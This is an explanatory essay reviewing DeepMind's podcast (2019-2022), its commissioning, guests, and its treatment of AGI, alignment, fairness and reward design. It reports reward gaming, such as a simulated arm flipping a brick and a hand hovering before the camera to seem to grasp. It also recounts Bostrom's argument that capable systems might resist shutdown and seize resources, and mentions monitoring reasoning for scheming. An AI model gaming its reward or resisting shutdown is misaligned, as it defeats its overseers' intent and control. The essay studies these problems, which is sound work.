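# DeepMind: The Podcast with Hannah Fry, seasons 1 and 2 (2019 to 2022)

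## Why DeepMind made a podcast, and how

*DeepMind: The Podcast* is a documentary series about artificial intelligence (AI) research at DeepMind, the London company that commissioned it. The British mathematician Hannah Fry presents it. Season 1 has eight episodes, released in August and September 2019, and season 2 has nine, released from January to March 2022. Both seasons are for listeners with no technical background. Their topics include whether machines could match human intelligence in general and how to make such machines safe.

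### The company

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. They wanted to build AI that would be useful for almost any problem, and they began with programs that learned to play old Atari games from scratch. Google bought the company in January 2014 for an undisclosed price. The news agency AFP's story *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports that put it between $400 million and $500 million. DeepMind therefore had a very large corporate parent when it made both seasons.

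By 2019 DeepMind's best-known product was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. It had learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and beat AlphaGo in 100 out of 100 games.

DeepMind's leadership has changed since the series came out. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu was taking over daily operations. Kavukcuoglu was director of research in 2019 and a guest on three episodes of season 1.

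### AGI, reward and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can, at least as well as people do. AlphaGo was not AGI, because it could only play Go. DeepMind's *The Podcast: Episode 7* (2019) describes the goal slightly differently, as a general-purpose learner that could work out many different kinds of problem "without being taught how". This describes how a system learns, whereas the usual definition is about how much it can do, so a system could learn in this general way and still fall well short of a person.

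In these years DeepMind favoured reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system, which researchers call an agent, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes actions that led to more reward more likely, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. The agent is trained to maximise the total reward over the whole task, so it can learn to sacrifice a chess piece for a win forty moves later. In a board game the reward can be as simple as one number for a win and a lower one for a loss. The first episode compares reinforcement learning to training a dog, with a biscuit as the reward.

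Outside board games, a designer has to decide what earns the reward. If a cleaning robot scores a point for every gram of dirt it picks up, it can score indefinitely by tipping the dirt out and picking it up again. This is called reward misspecification, which means choosing a reward that the system can maximise in ways the designer did not want.

Alignment is the wider problem of making an AI system pursue what the people responsible for it intend. Jan Leike, a research scientist at DeepMind in 2019, described the aim in the fourth episode, *AI, Robot*, as "something we actually wanted, not just what we said we wanted". One technique is learning from human preferences. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour and pick the better one, and the system trains on those judgements instead of a hand-written reward.

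### DeepMind's reasons

DeepMind explained why it made the podcast in *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast* (Fildes and Christie, 2019), posted on its website on 16 August 2019, four days before the first episodes. Staff often heard the same questions at science festivals and talks: what AI is, what it is good for, whether it is safe, and how to get involved. They could not meet everyone who wanted to ask, and a podcast would reach more people. Fildes and Christie also thought the format suited AI because it left room for nuance and let listeners hear directly from the researchers. Many existing podcasts about AI addressed a technical audience, but this one was for curious people with no technical training.

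The choice of topics came from a gap Fildes and Christie saw in public discussion. People were already talking a great deal about what AI might lead to, good and bad, but there was "surprisingly little about how AI research is done". So the series began with what AI researchers do all day. That is a good idea for a documentary, but it also tilts the whole series. A programme about researchers' daily work will naturally spend longer on robot arms and video games than on whether a company should be trying to build AGI at all, even if "Is it safe?" is one of the questions it set out to answer.

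The post acknowledges that organisations around the world do AI research, but the series mostly features DeepMind's own staff. It calls this "a practical decision" that made it easier to record interviews and test ideas, which is quite plausible for a company making its first podcast. That decision also did more than any other to determine what kind of programme this would be. The post invited listeners to write in if they thought the series should look beyond DeepMind. Asked whether there would be a second season, it answered, "We honestly don't know!"

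A second season followed two and a half years later. In *DeepMind: The Podcast returns for Season 2*, Fildes, Yousif and colleagues (2022) gave a broader aim. They wrote that AI was among the most significant technologies of the age, and that the company wanted to help people understand its potential and how researchers create it. Both launch posts attribute the difficulties to "the whole field", which is "wrestling" with them in 2019 and "grappling" with them in 2022, while the breakthroughs they present are mostly DeepMind's.

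### Presenter, producer and money

Fry came from outside the company. DeepMind's biography lists her as Professor in the Mathematics of Cities at University College London, and she was a regular presenter for the BBC. Her book *Hello World*, about the growing role of algorithms in medicine, justice and transport, came out in September 2018, around when work on the podcast began. In it, she argues that algorithms are not objective and carry the biases of their design and data, so she had already taken a public position on some of the topics the series would cover. The ethics episodes in both seasons list the book as further reading.

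According to Fildes and Christie, Fry also worked with DeepMind for 12 months to choose the topics. An outsider therefore helped decide what the series covered, but so did the company it is about, which would be unusual in a broadcaster's documentary.

Whistledown, a British production company, made the programmes. David Prest, who edited both seasons, founded the company after nine years at BBC Radio 4. It has supplied the BBC since 1999 and also makes branded podcasts for clients including Ikea, Microsoft and EasyJet, according to Whistledown's *The Team*. Eleni Shaw composed the theme music, with help in season 1 from WaveNet, DeepMind's system for generating audio.

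DeepMind paid for this podcast about itself. The credits of every episode include the line "Commissioned by DeepMind", and Whistledown's *DeepMind: The Podcast* page lists the client as Google. The team list in the Webby Awards' *DeepMind: The Podcast* entry has Jon Fildes, who co-wrote both launch posts, as commissioner and executive producer, and Fry as a freelance host. It also includes Jon Steinback, DeepMind's head of creative and marketing. The season 2 credits in the Lovie Awards' *Best Branded Podcast or Segment* (2022) similarly list Whistledown as producer and DeepMind as commissioner. Neither the credits nor the launch posts give the fee or, more importantly, identify who had the final say on the edit.

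### The episodes

The dates and running times below come from the podcast's feed, as copied in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of Google DeepMind*.

| No. | Title | Released | Minutes | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | AI and neuroscience: The virtuous circle | 20 Aug 2019 | 34 | Brains and AI |
| 1.2 | Go to Zero | 20 Aug 2019 | 26 | AlphaGo and AlphaZero |
| 1.3 | Life is like a game | 20 Aug 2019 | 27 | Video games |
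| 1.4 | AI, Robot | 20 Aug 2019 | 33 | Robotics, with safety |
| 1.5 | Out of the lab | 27 Aug 2019 | 31 | Eye disease, proteins, energy |
| 1.6 | AI for everyone | 3 Sept 2019 | 29 | Ethics |
| 1.7 | Towards the future | 10 Sept 2019 | 26 | AGI |
| 1.8 | Demis Hassabis: The interview | 17 Sept 2019 | 37 | Hassabis's life and views |
| 2.1 | A breakthrough unfolds | 25 Jan 2022 | 39 | Protein structure |
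| 2.2 | Speaking of intelligence | 25 Jan 2022 | 38 | Language models |
| 2.3 | Better together | 1 Feb 2022 | 35 | Cooperation |
| 2.4 | Let's get physical | 8 Feb 2022 | 34 | Robotics |
| 2.5 | The road to AGI | 15 Feb 2022 | 33 | AGI |
| 2.6 | AI for science | 16 Feb 2022 | 34 | Science |
| 2.7 | Me, myself and AI | 22 Feb 2022 | 36 | Voices, weather, football |
| 2.8 | Fair for all | 1 Mar 2022 | 33 | Ethics |
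| 2.9 | The promise of AI | 15 Mar 2022 | 30 | AGI, with Hassabis |

Going by the episode descriptions, two of the eight episodes in season 1 deal mainly with AGI, safety or ethics ("AI for everyone" and "Towards the future"), as do three of the nine in season 2 ("The road to AGI", "Fair for all" and "The promise of AI"). Some borderline episodes could raise the count. "Speaking of intelligence" covers whether language alone could lead to AGI, along with the ethical problems of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. The Hassabis interview in season 1 touches on what worries him about AI. No episode appears to be mainly about safety. The closest is "AI, Robot", which also covers robot arms picking up plastic bricks. The reading list for that episode, in DeepMind's *The Podcast: Episode 4* (2019), gives safety more weight.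 Most of its eleven items concern AI risk or safety techniques, and only one is plainly about robots.

The feed's dates are more reliable than the history in the episode descriptions. The description of "A breakthrough unfolds" dates the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to December 2019, but it came in 2020. The description of "Go to Zero" presents the March 2016 match as the first time a program beat a professional Go player, but AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, in October 2015.

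Season 2 was a somewhat bigger production. It involved six months of recording and over 30 original interviews, according to the press release reprinted in Podnews' *DeepMind launches season two of its chart-topping AI podcast*. The average episode grew from about 30 minutes to about 35, and the whole season runs a little over five hours, compared with four for the first. The subjects also changed. Two early episodes in 2019 were about games, while the 2022 season opened with two episodes on proteins and language models and covered games as part of its episode on AGI.

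### Who got to speak

DeepMind could offer interviews with many of its own people, which an outside broadcaster probably could not. Fry tours the headquarters, visits the robotics laboratory and plays the video game StarCraft II with Oriol Vinyals, a lead researcher on the program that beat a top professional at the game. According to Fildes and Christie, many of the season 1 guests were talking to the public about their work for the first time. Hassabis gives a full-length interview in each season. Legg appears only in the second, and Suleyman, who announced in December 2019 that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google, appears in neither.

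Commissioned programmes seldom invite people to argue against the client, and the guest lists fit that pattern. MyPodcastData's copy of the feed names 23 interviewees in season 1, three of whom worked outside DeepMind. Two were the chess players Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, who had written a book about AlphaZero with an introduction by Hassabis. The third was Pearse Keane, an eye specialist at Moorfields, the London hospital that partnered with DeepMind on eye disease research.

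Five of the 31 people named in season 2 are from outside DeepMind. The AlphaFold episode includes Charles Mowbray and Monique Wasuna of the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative and John McGeehan, an enzyme researcher at the University of Portsmouth. The episode on DeepMind's rain forecasts includes Niall Robinson of the Met Office, Britain's weather service. The fifth is Meredith Palmer, an ecologist at Princeton. *Diving into the DeepMind podcast* (2019), a post on an American Mathematical Society blog, records that she had co-written a post for DeepMind's blog with Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of science, and others.

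These eight people mostly used DeepMind's work, collaborated on it or wrote about it. None of them appears in "AI, Robot" or in an episode mainly about AGI or ethics. Every listed guest in those episodes was on DeepMind's staff, and Fry was the only outsider.

Who paid for the series does not explain all of this. A series about researchers' daily work would have featured many researchers whoever commissioned it, and some of the staff guests worked on safety or ethics. Verity Harding, for example, co-led DeepMind Ethics and Society, the unit the company launched in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. DeepMind also shared its critics' concerns with listeners. The reading lists link to a good deal of outside argument, including the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of biased software in criminal sentencing, Joy Buolamwini's spoken-word piece about systems that fail to recognise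 prominent black women, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how advanced AI could go badly wrong. The season 2 lists add BBC lectures by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. After the 2019 invitation to say whether the series should look beyond DeepMind, the share of outside guests rose from about one in eight in season 1 to about one in six in season 2.

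## Season 1, 2019: safety, ethics and the case for AGI

Season 1 first covers safety in its robotics episode, "AI, Robot". Its five guests are the software engineer Jackie Kay and the research scientists Raia Hadsell, Murray Shanahan, Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike. They discuss how to train machines to behave as intended and why common sense matters. Krakovna and Leike worked on safety. Krakovna had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, according to the introduction to *Victoria Krakovna on AGI ruin*.

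In its notes for the episode, DeepMind told listeners to forget science fiction's superintelligent robots because the reality was "more prosaic". But the reading list below includes *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom's central argument does not depend on robots. He argues that a system with almost any goal would achieve more of it by gaining resources and stopping people from switching it off. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could therefore be dangerous without any malice.

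### Bricks and backflips

DeepMind had already seen a small version of the wrong-goal problem in a 2017 experiment, in which Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at the company wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the arm learned to raise that face by flipping the brick over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues later used this as an example of reward misspecification in a DeepMind blog post, *Specification gaming* (2020). In the episode, Leike describes the same gap between what people want and what they ask for.

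The reading list also links to two blog posts, one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI, on learning from human preferences. Both describe joint research that Paul Christiano, Leike and colleagues published in 2017 as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their best-known example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A good backflip is hard to define in a formula but easy to recognise, so they trained the robot like this:

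1. The robot starts by moving at random, and the software records short clips of what it does.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. The person can also call a tie or skip the pair.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score the robot's behaviour so that the clips the person prefers get higher totals.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the robot to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.
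5. The improved robot produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. The software favours pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree, because the person's answer is most useful there.

The third step uses a rule to turn scores into predicted choices. If clips A and B have total scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)). Equal totals give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the person's choices as closely as possible.

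After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. When the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand instead, they got a clumsier flip. They also reported a weakness in the method. The person rewarded what looked right, so a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping. Learning from human preferences later became a standard part of training chatbots, including ChatGPT.

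Leike discussed this weakness in much more detail in December 2019, in an interview with Lucas Perry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast on AI alignment. One of the interview's main topics is recursive reward modelling, a proposal for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. People first train simpler AI systems with the backflip method, then use those systems to help them judge a harder task. In 2018 Leike and colleagues used computer chip design as an example. Nobody can tell by looking whether a design is good, but helper systems could estimate its speed and heat and search it for security flaws. The proposal only works if checking work is easier than doing it, and if the helpers' mistakes do not build up.

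The comparison is a little unfair, because Perry's listeners mostly knew the field, while this half-hour programme was for beginners and also had to explain robot arms. Still, people can see whether a robot has stacked two bricks, but they may not be able to check the work of an AGI. By 2019 that was already a central problem in Leike's research.

### Misuse and fairness

A system can also do exactly what its owner wants and still harm other people. The sixth episode, *AI for everyone*, takes up this concern. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, says that ethics means something different now that technology is "in everybody's hands". Verity Harding of DeepMind Ethics and Society worries about people using AI in ways its makers did not intend. In AMS's summary, her point is that the same technology can transform society for better or worse.

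The episode's main example is criminal justice. Judges can rule differently in similar cases, and software might make rulings more consistent. But if past decisions reflect racial prejudice, a system that learns from them can repeat it. Research scientist William Isaac warns that algorithms are not necessarily more objective than people. Isaac and a colleague, Silvia Chiappa, also explain that fairness is hard to define and even harder to measure.

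DeepMind's reading list includes a 2016 ProPublica investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, because people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

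Both sides could be right, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a program flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. By those two measures it treats the groups identically. Yet it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who won't reoffend in the first group, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. When reoffending rates differ, no imperfect program can equalise all three measures, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters most.

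Chiappa and Isaac had published their own approach in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2018). They ask how a characteristic such as sex or race came to affect an outcome. If a university admits fewer women because it marks them down, that is unfair. If it admits fewer because women apply more often to departments with few places, whether that is unfair depends on why they apply there. This approach is more informative than comparing percentages, but it requires people to agree on what caused the pattern, which is often what they disagree about.

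Harding led Ethics and Society with Sean Legassick. The unit was set up to study issues such as privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI, and its outside advisers included Bostrom and the economist Diane Coyle. It did not remain a prominent part of the company. The 2022 reading list for DeepMind's *Fair for all* still linked to an Ethics & Society page, but Harding had left by then, and Google DeepMind now presents this work under the heading of responsibility and safety. Ibrahim co-chairs an internal council that reviews the company's projects.

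### A general-purpose learner

In the seventh episode, DeepMind's *Towards the future* (2019), Koray Kavukcuoglu describes DeepMind's work towards a general-purpose learner. The reading list includes an attempt to define that ambition mathematically, by Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and score an agent π like this:

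Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The agent's score is the weighted sum of these rewards over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 has a weight of about a millionth. AlphaGo, which can only play Go, would score badly. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no general procedure finds the shortest program. The formula is useful mainly because it gives "general" a definite meaning without referring to human beings.

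Kavukcuoglu returned to the podcast on 19 November 2026, by then in charge of Google DeepMind. The episode covers Google's Gemini models, why products are essential to building AGI, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. The episode description contrasts this with 2019, when the company "was focused on specialized breakthroughs like AlphaGo and AlphaFold" (Google DeepMind, 2026). That fairly describes what DeepMind had achieved by 2019, but the aim Kavukcuoglu described to Fry that year was already general.

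### Hassabis's case for AGI

The season ends with an interview with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. He says there is no agreed definition of AGI. His own starts with a system "capable of a wide range of tasks", and human-level AGI would match people at nearly every cognitive task. Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, this definition uses human abilities as the standard.

His main evidence that such a system is possible is the brain, the only proof we have that general intelligence can exist. He also uses the brain to decide where to put effort. Engineers developed reinforcement learning first, and in the 1990s scientists found that the brain uses a form of it, so DeepMind had reason to persist when early attempts failed. This is a sensible argument for not giving up on a method, but it is little help in judging how long success will take or whether the other necessary parts are within reach.

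His case for AGI rests on what he calls "root node problems", whose solutions would make many other advances possible. He has a list of between one and two dozen. His example is clean, cheap energy. Desalination can already turn seawater into drinking water, but poor countries cannot afford the energy it uses. He argues that much better batteries or solar panels would solve the water problem "almost straight away". Similarly, he thinks tackling climate change requires either far more cooperation between people or enormous improvements in technology, and he sees little sign of that cooperation in politics.

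The energy example supports AI in science better than it supports AGI. Hassabis imagines "an AlphaZero like system" finding a new battery material, but AlphaZero is a specialised program for board games. If specialised systems can solve the root node problems, society could have many of the benefits without the risks of building a machine that matches people at everything. Even with cheap energy, someone would still have to pay for the desalination plants and pipes. Hassabis's broader argument for AGI is that human intelligence built modern civilisation, so more intelligence should make almost anything possible. "Whatever your question, the answer is AI," he tells Fry, though he admits that this is a little flippant.

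### Signposts

Fry asks how Hassabis will know when DeepMind has finished. He names several signposts: a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery by an AI system, natural conversation, and the ability to learn abstract concepts. He says these are abilities that "we're nowhere near yet".

That soon looked too cautious about conversation. In February 2019 OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT. Chatbots now talk fluently about almost anything, including abstract ideas. The Nobel signpost is harder to judge. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, as Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) recounts. But that prize went to people who had chosen a problem and built a system to solve it, whereas in 2019 he was waiting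 for a system that "comes up with" the discovery. In late 2026 AI systems do much more of that work themselves, so whether they pass the test increasingly depends on how much human help it allows.

Hassabis's language about AGI has changed. Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026 to study the consequences of AGI, and in its opening essay Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika of Google write "As we near AGI". In *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Constantin (2026) also reported that the company considers AGI close. Oriol Vinyals, Fry's StarCraft guest in season 1 and now a co-leader of Gemini, thinks the standard for AGI has risen too. In 凤凰网's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese version of an interview, he says that many people would have called today's models AGI seven years ago, and that the most important thing they still lack is the ability to keep learning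 from real experience.

### Proofs, brain scans and publication

Hassabis begins his discussion of safety with alignment, the problem covered in "AI, Robot". He says that Legg leads a team working on it and that "a lot more work" remains for the next decade or two. If AGI is near in 2026, it may arrive before the alignment work that Hassabis expected to come first.

He hopes for mathematical proof that a system built in a certain way will stay within certain limits, an idea he took up again in season 2. He also hopes for progress on a project called virtual brain analytics, which would examine artificial neural networks much as brain scanners show which parts of a person's brain are active during a task. Researchers now call this kind of work interpretability, and it has grown into a large field. An episode that Google DeepMind released in July 2026 covers its discoveries and its "inherent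 limits". Researchers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers must try to keep this possible, so that people can watch for scheming and deception. These methods provide useful evidence about what a system is doing, but they can't guarantee its limits as a proof would.

Hassabis is less sure about publishing research. Early in the interview he says that DeepMind has "always published everything". He explains that peer review improves the work, and that the best protection against competitors is to be working on the next idea by the time they read about the last one. When Fry asks about people who might misuse AI, he wonders whether research with dangerous uses should still be shared freely. He would like AI researchers to learn from biologists, who have spent decades working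 out rules with regulators and the public. DeepMind did become more secretive, but competition seems to have been a large part of the reason. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind was holding back some strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

### Leading in order to be heard

Fry asks whether other technology companies follow DeepMind's lead on ethics. Hassabis hopes that they will, since DeepMind is ahead technically "for the moment". He thinks the technical lead matters because, if you are not among the leaders, "why would anyone listen to what you have to say" on ethics? He says the same goes for countries and individuals.

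This argument has some merit. A leading company often knows what its systems can do before anyone else does. It can also show that a safety measure is practical by using it, and it gives something up when it refuses to do certain work.

But every competitor can reason the same way. If each needs to be near the front to have a say, each has a moral reason to go faster, and together they leave less time for safety. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They co-founded OpenAI later that year. Under the Asilomar AI Principles, on the reading list for the previous episode, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis's argument gives a company a reason not to cooperate whenever doing so would mean falling behind. The argument is weakest where ethics matters most, because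 a company that has to stay in front to be heard can hardly recommend slowing down and then slow down alone.

Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute, his research centre at Oxford, are a counterexample. Neither had built a leading AI system, but DeepMind listened to them because their arguments were good. In the interview, Hassabis credits Bostrom with raising some of the questions that Legg's team works on, and says that DeepMind talks "all the time" with the institute.

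Hassabis tells Fry that society has to decide how people use AI and who benefits from it. He does not suggest that society might also decide whether a company should build AGI.

### Military and surveillance work

In the interview, Hassabis says that DeepMind has committed not to work on applications such as "military and surveillance", because they would be bad for society. This commitment was broader than Google's policy. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms, but Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

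On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis and Manyika announced the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". In the new principles Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out weapons or surveillance. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense chose Gemini as the first model for GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff.

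Dropping the commitment is hard to reconcile with what Hassabis told Fry in 2019, because he had not made it conditional on what other countries did, though he could reasonably say that the world had changed since then. It also counts against his argument that being a leader in the field would help DeepMind promote such limits. DeepMind stayed near the front, as he wanted, but the need to stay ahead of rival countries became a reason to drop one of them.

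### Fry's verdict

Fry ends the season with her own opinion. She says that she is normally sceptical, has little time for "overly optimistic marketing talk" and likes to roll her eyes at futurists at technology conferences. But after 12 months of visiting DeepMind, she has decided that something special is happening in AI. She says researchers are solving, one after another, problems that seemed out of reach a few years earlier, and are working on the dangers of AI as well as the benefits. She will therefore "join Demis in being optimistic about the future".

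Fry was right about the speed of progress, more so than most people in 2019. Fast progress is a reason to expect powerful AI, but it doesn't show that powerful AI will turn out well. Her evidence for a good outcome was that thoughtful people were working on the risks, and nearly everyone she had interviewed about those risks worked for DeepMind.

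## Season 2, 2022: timelines, reward and the idea of a pause

By the time season 2 came out, DeepMind's methods had produced a major scientific result. In November 2020 its AlphaFold system beat every other entrant in a blind test of predicting protein shapes, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, which can take months or years for a single protein. The season opens with the team that built AlphaFold.

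Language models had also improved quickly. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and DeepMind announced its own large model, Gopher, seven weeks before the season began.

### Language and fairness

A language model predicts the next word of a text by giving every possible word a probability, and training raises the probability of the word that came next in the training text. The model writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Its training text comes largely from the internet, so it learns insults and falsehoods along with grammar and facts.

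"Speaking of intelligence" came out ten months before ChatGPT. In the episode description, Google DeepMind calls the recent progress "extraordinary" and the results "very convincing", but warns of "significant ethical challenges". One of the guests, Laura Weidinger, had just led a DeepMind paper that listed 21 risks of language models, covering most of the complaints people later made about ChatGPT. The risks included discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, and people trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human.

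The reading list also links to a DeepMind study of how to make language models less toxic. The methods worked well when software scored the models' text for toxicity. But they also made the models worse at handling text by and about marginalised groups, and human reviewers often disagreed when the software called a passage toxic. As with the upside-down brick in season 1, the score did not quite measure what the researchers wanted.

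"Fair for all" continues the ethics theme of season 1. William Isaac returns, joined by Shakir Mohamed, Sasha Brown, Kevin McKee and Obum Ekeke, to discuss racial and gender bias, misuse, and why it matters who builds the technology. DeepMind's reading list includes a news story about a photo-sharpening program that turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Many different faces look the same when shrunk to a few pixels, and the program mostly produced white ones.

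McKee, Mohamed and colleagues had also published a paper in 2021 on a problem that doesn't arise in season 1's criminal justice example. Fairness tests compare groups, so the tester has to know who belongs to which group. Companies often have no data on people's sexuality or gender identity, and collecting it could put those people in danger. Without this data, nobody can easily check whether a system treats them fairly.

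### Legg's even odds

In the fifth episode, *The road to AGI* (2022), Shane Legg recalls that ten or twelve years earlier AGI was considered "lunatic fringe". Researchers rolled their eyes and walked away when he mentioned it, and some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. He tells Fry that he sees about a 50-50 chance of AGI by around 2030. He adds that if it takes longer than a decade, it might take three decades.

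Legg had held roughly this view for 20 years. He explained why in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. A book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil had convinced him in 2001 that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He expected this growth to make algorithms that could use both at scale increasingly valuable, and better algorithms to attract more investment in computing and data. He also expected systems in the 2020s to train on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and thought this would eventually lead to AGI.

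In 2011 he gave the forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of later dates. It peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. The median, the date with even odds, was about 2027 if the curve starts in 2011, earlier than the mean because of the long tail. His answer to Fry in 2022 was therefore slightly more cautious than his old forecast.

Legg was right about computing and data when few people in the field took AGI seriously, which is impressive. The last step of his argument is weaker, because those trends don't show how much more than a lifetime's data a system needs, or whether data is the main thing it lacks.

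He returned to the podcast in December 2025 for Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. He gives a 50-50 chance that what he calls minimal AGI, a system that can do the kinds of thinking "people can typically do", will arrive by 2028. He says AI is not there yet. It speaks far more languages than any person, but it is poor at learning new skills over time, as a person does in a new job, and at some simple visual tasks, such as counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

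Full AGI, in Legg's terms, could do everything that human minds have achieved, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. In 2022 he said "AGI" without distinguishing between the two, so the move from 2030 to 2028 does not necessarily mean he now expects faster progress.

Legg also proposes a test for minimal AGI. The system would first have to match typical human performance on thousands of tasks. A team would then spend a month or two looking for any mental task that most people can do and the system can't, and they could examine its inner workings. If they found such a task, the system would fail. The test is demanding, and much clearer than asking whether a system seems intelligent.

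### Whether reward is enough

"The road to AGI" also considers how to build such a system. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, wrote the paper *Reward is Enough* (2021) with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They argue that perception, memory, language and the other abilities we associate with intelligence help an agent to earn reward. An agent that is good enough at maximising reward in a rich enough environment should therefore develop these abilities without anyone building each one in.

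One of their examples is a squirrel whose only reward comes from food. To eat all winter, it has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its store and deal with other squirrels. Silver has made the same argument about common sense. In an interview that Buteau quotes in *Lessons from David Silver*, he said that if common sense is useful to a system, it should help the system achieve its goals.

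These abilities are plausibly useful for getting reward, but it is much less clear that a machine could find them all by trial and error in a reasonable time, given that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the squirrel. Silver tells Fry that he "cannot offer any guarantee" that powerful enough algorithms exist, but he thinks the possibility is a good enough reason to try very hard.

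The episode's main example of progress is MuZero, a DeepMind system that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. It learned to predict how its moves would affect the game, then used those predictions to plan ahead. But it trained on each game separately, and every game came with a score.

Raia Hadsell, DeepMind's director of robotics, asks in the episode, "Where do we get that reward from?" Rewards are hard to design, and she finds it hard to imagine one that could drive a system to learn everything else. MuZero's first use outside games supports her point. In early 2022 DeepMind used it to compress YouTube videos, a task with many requirements and no natural winner. The engineers defined a win as an improvement on the system's earlier results. This reduced the data needed by about 4% on average, but people had to design the reward.

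When Fry puts Hadsell's question to Silver, he calls it "slightly off the mark". He thinks almost any reward might produce amazing abilities in a complex enough environment. There could be many forms of intelligence, each with its own target, and he says it's fine if some future AIs try to control satellites, some to sail boats and some to win at chess.

This is a good answer to which reward would make a system intelligent, but it doesn't tell us which reward would make the system do what people want, and it makes that second question more pressing. If memory and planning help with almost any goal, so do money, computing power and not being switched off, as Bostrom argued. Today's chess programs don't try to get these things because they have no information about anything beyond the board. A system with general intelligence might try to get them even if its only goal were to win at chess.

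### A resting heart rate of zero

Fry gave a good example of this problem when Silver returned for Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025). He argues that AI should learn more from its own experience and less from human data. A person would state a goal in ordinary words, such as getting healthier, and the system would turn it into numbers it could measure and improve. Fry points out that if the system simply minimises resting heart rate, the best possible result is zero.

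Suppose the system earns one point for every beat per minute below 70. Months of exercise might lower a person's resting heart rate from 70 to 60, which earns 10 points, while killing the person lowers it to zero and earns 70. The designer could reward the system for getting as close as possible to 55, but then it might prescribe a drug that slows the heart instead of exercise. Each correction removes one bad solution, and a more capable system is better at finding another.

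Silver's answer is to let the reward change. The system might begin with heart rate, then add anxiety to its calculation when the user says that it matters too. He applies the same idea to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible covers the world with them. If the system's overall goal were human well-being, he says, it would notice when the paperclips began to distress people and change what it was doing.

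This is better than a fixed score because nobody has to list everything they care about in advance. But feedback only helps if it comes in time, and a user who has died can't give any. People also have to notice what is wrong, which they failed to do with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Even the overall goal needs some measure of well-being. If the system relies on signs of distress, it could do well by removing the causes, or by making people less able to show their distress.

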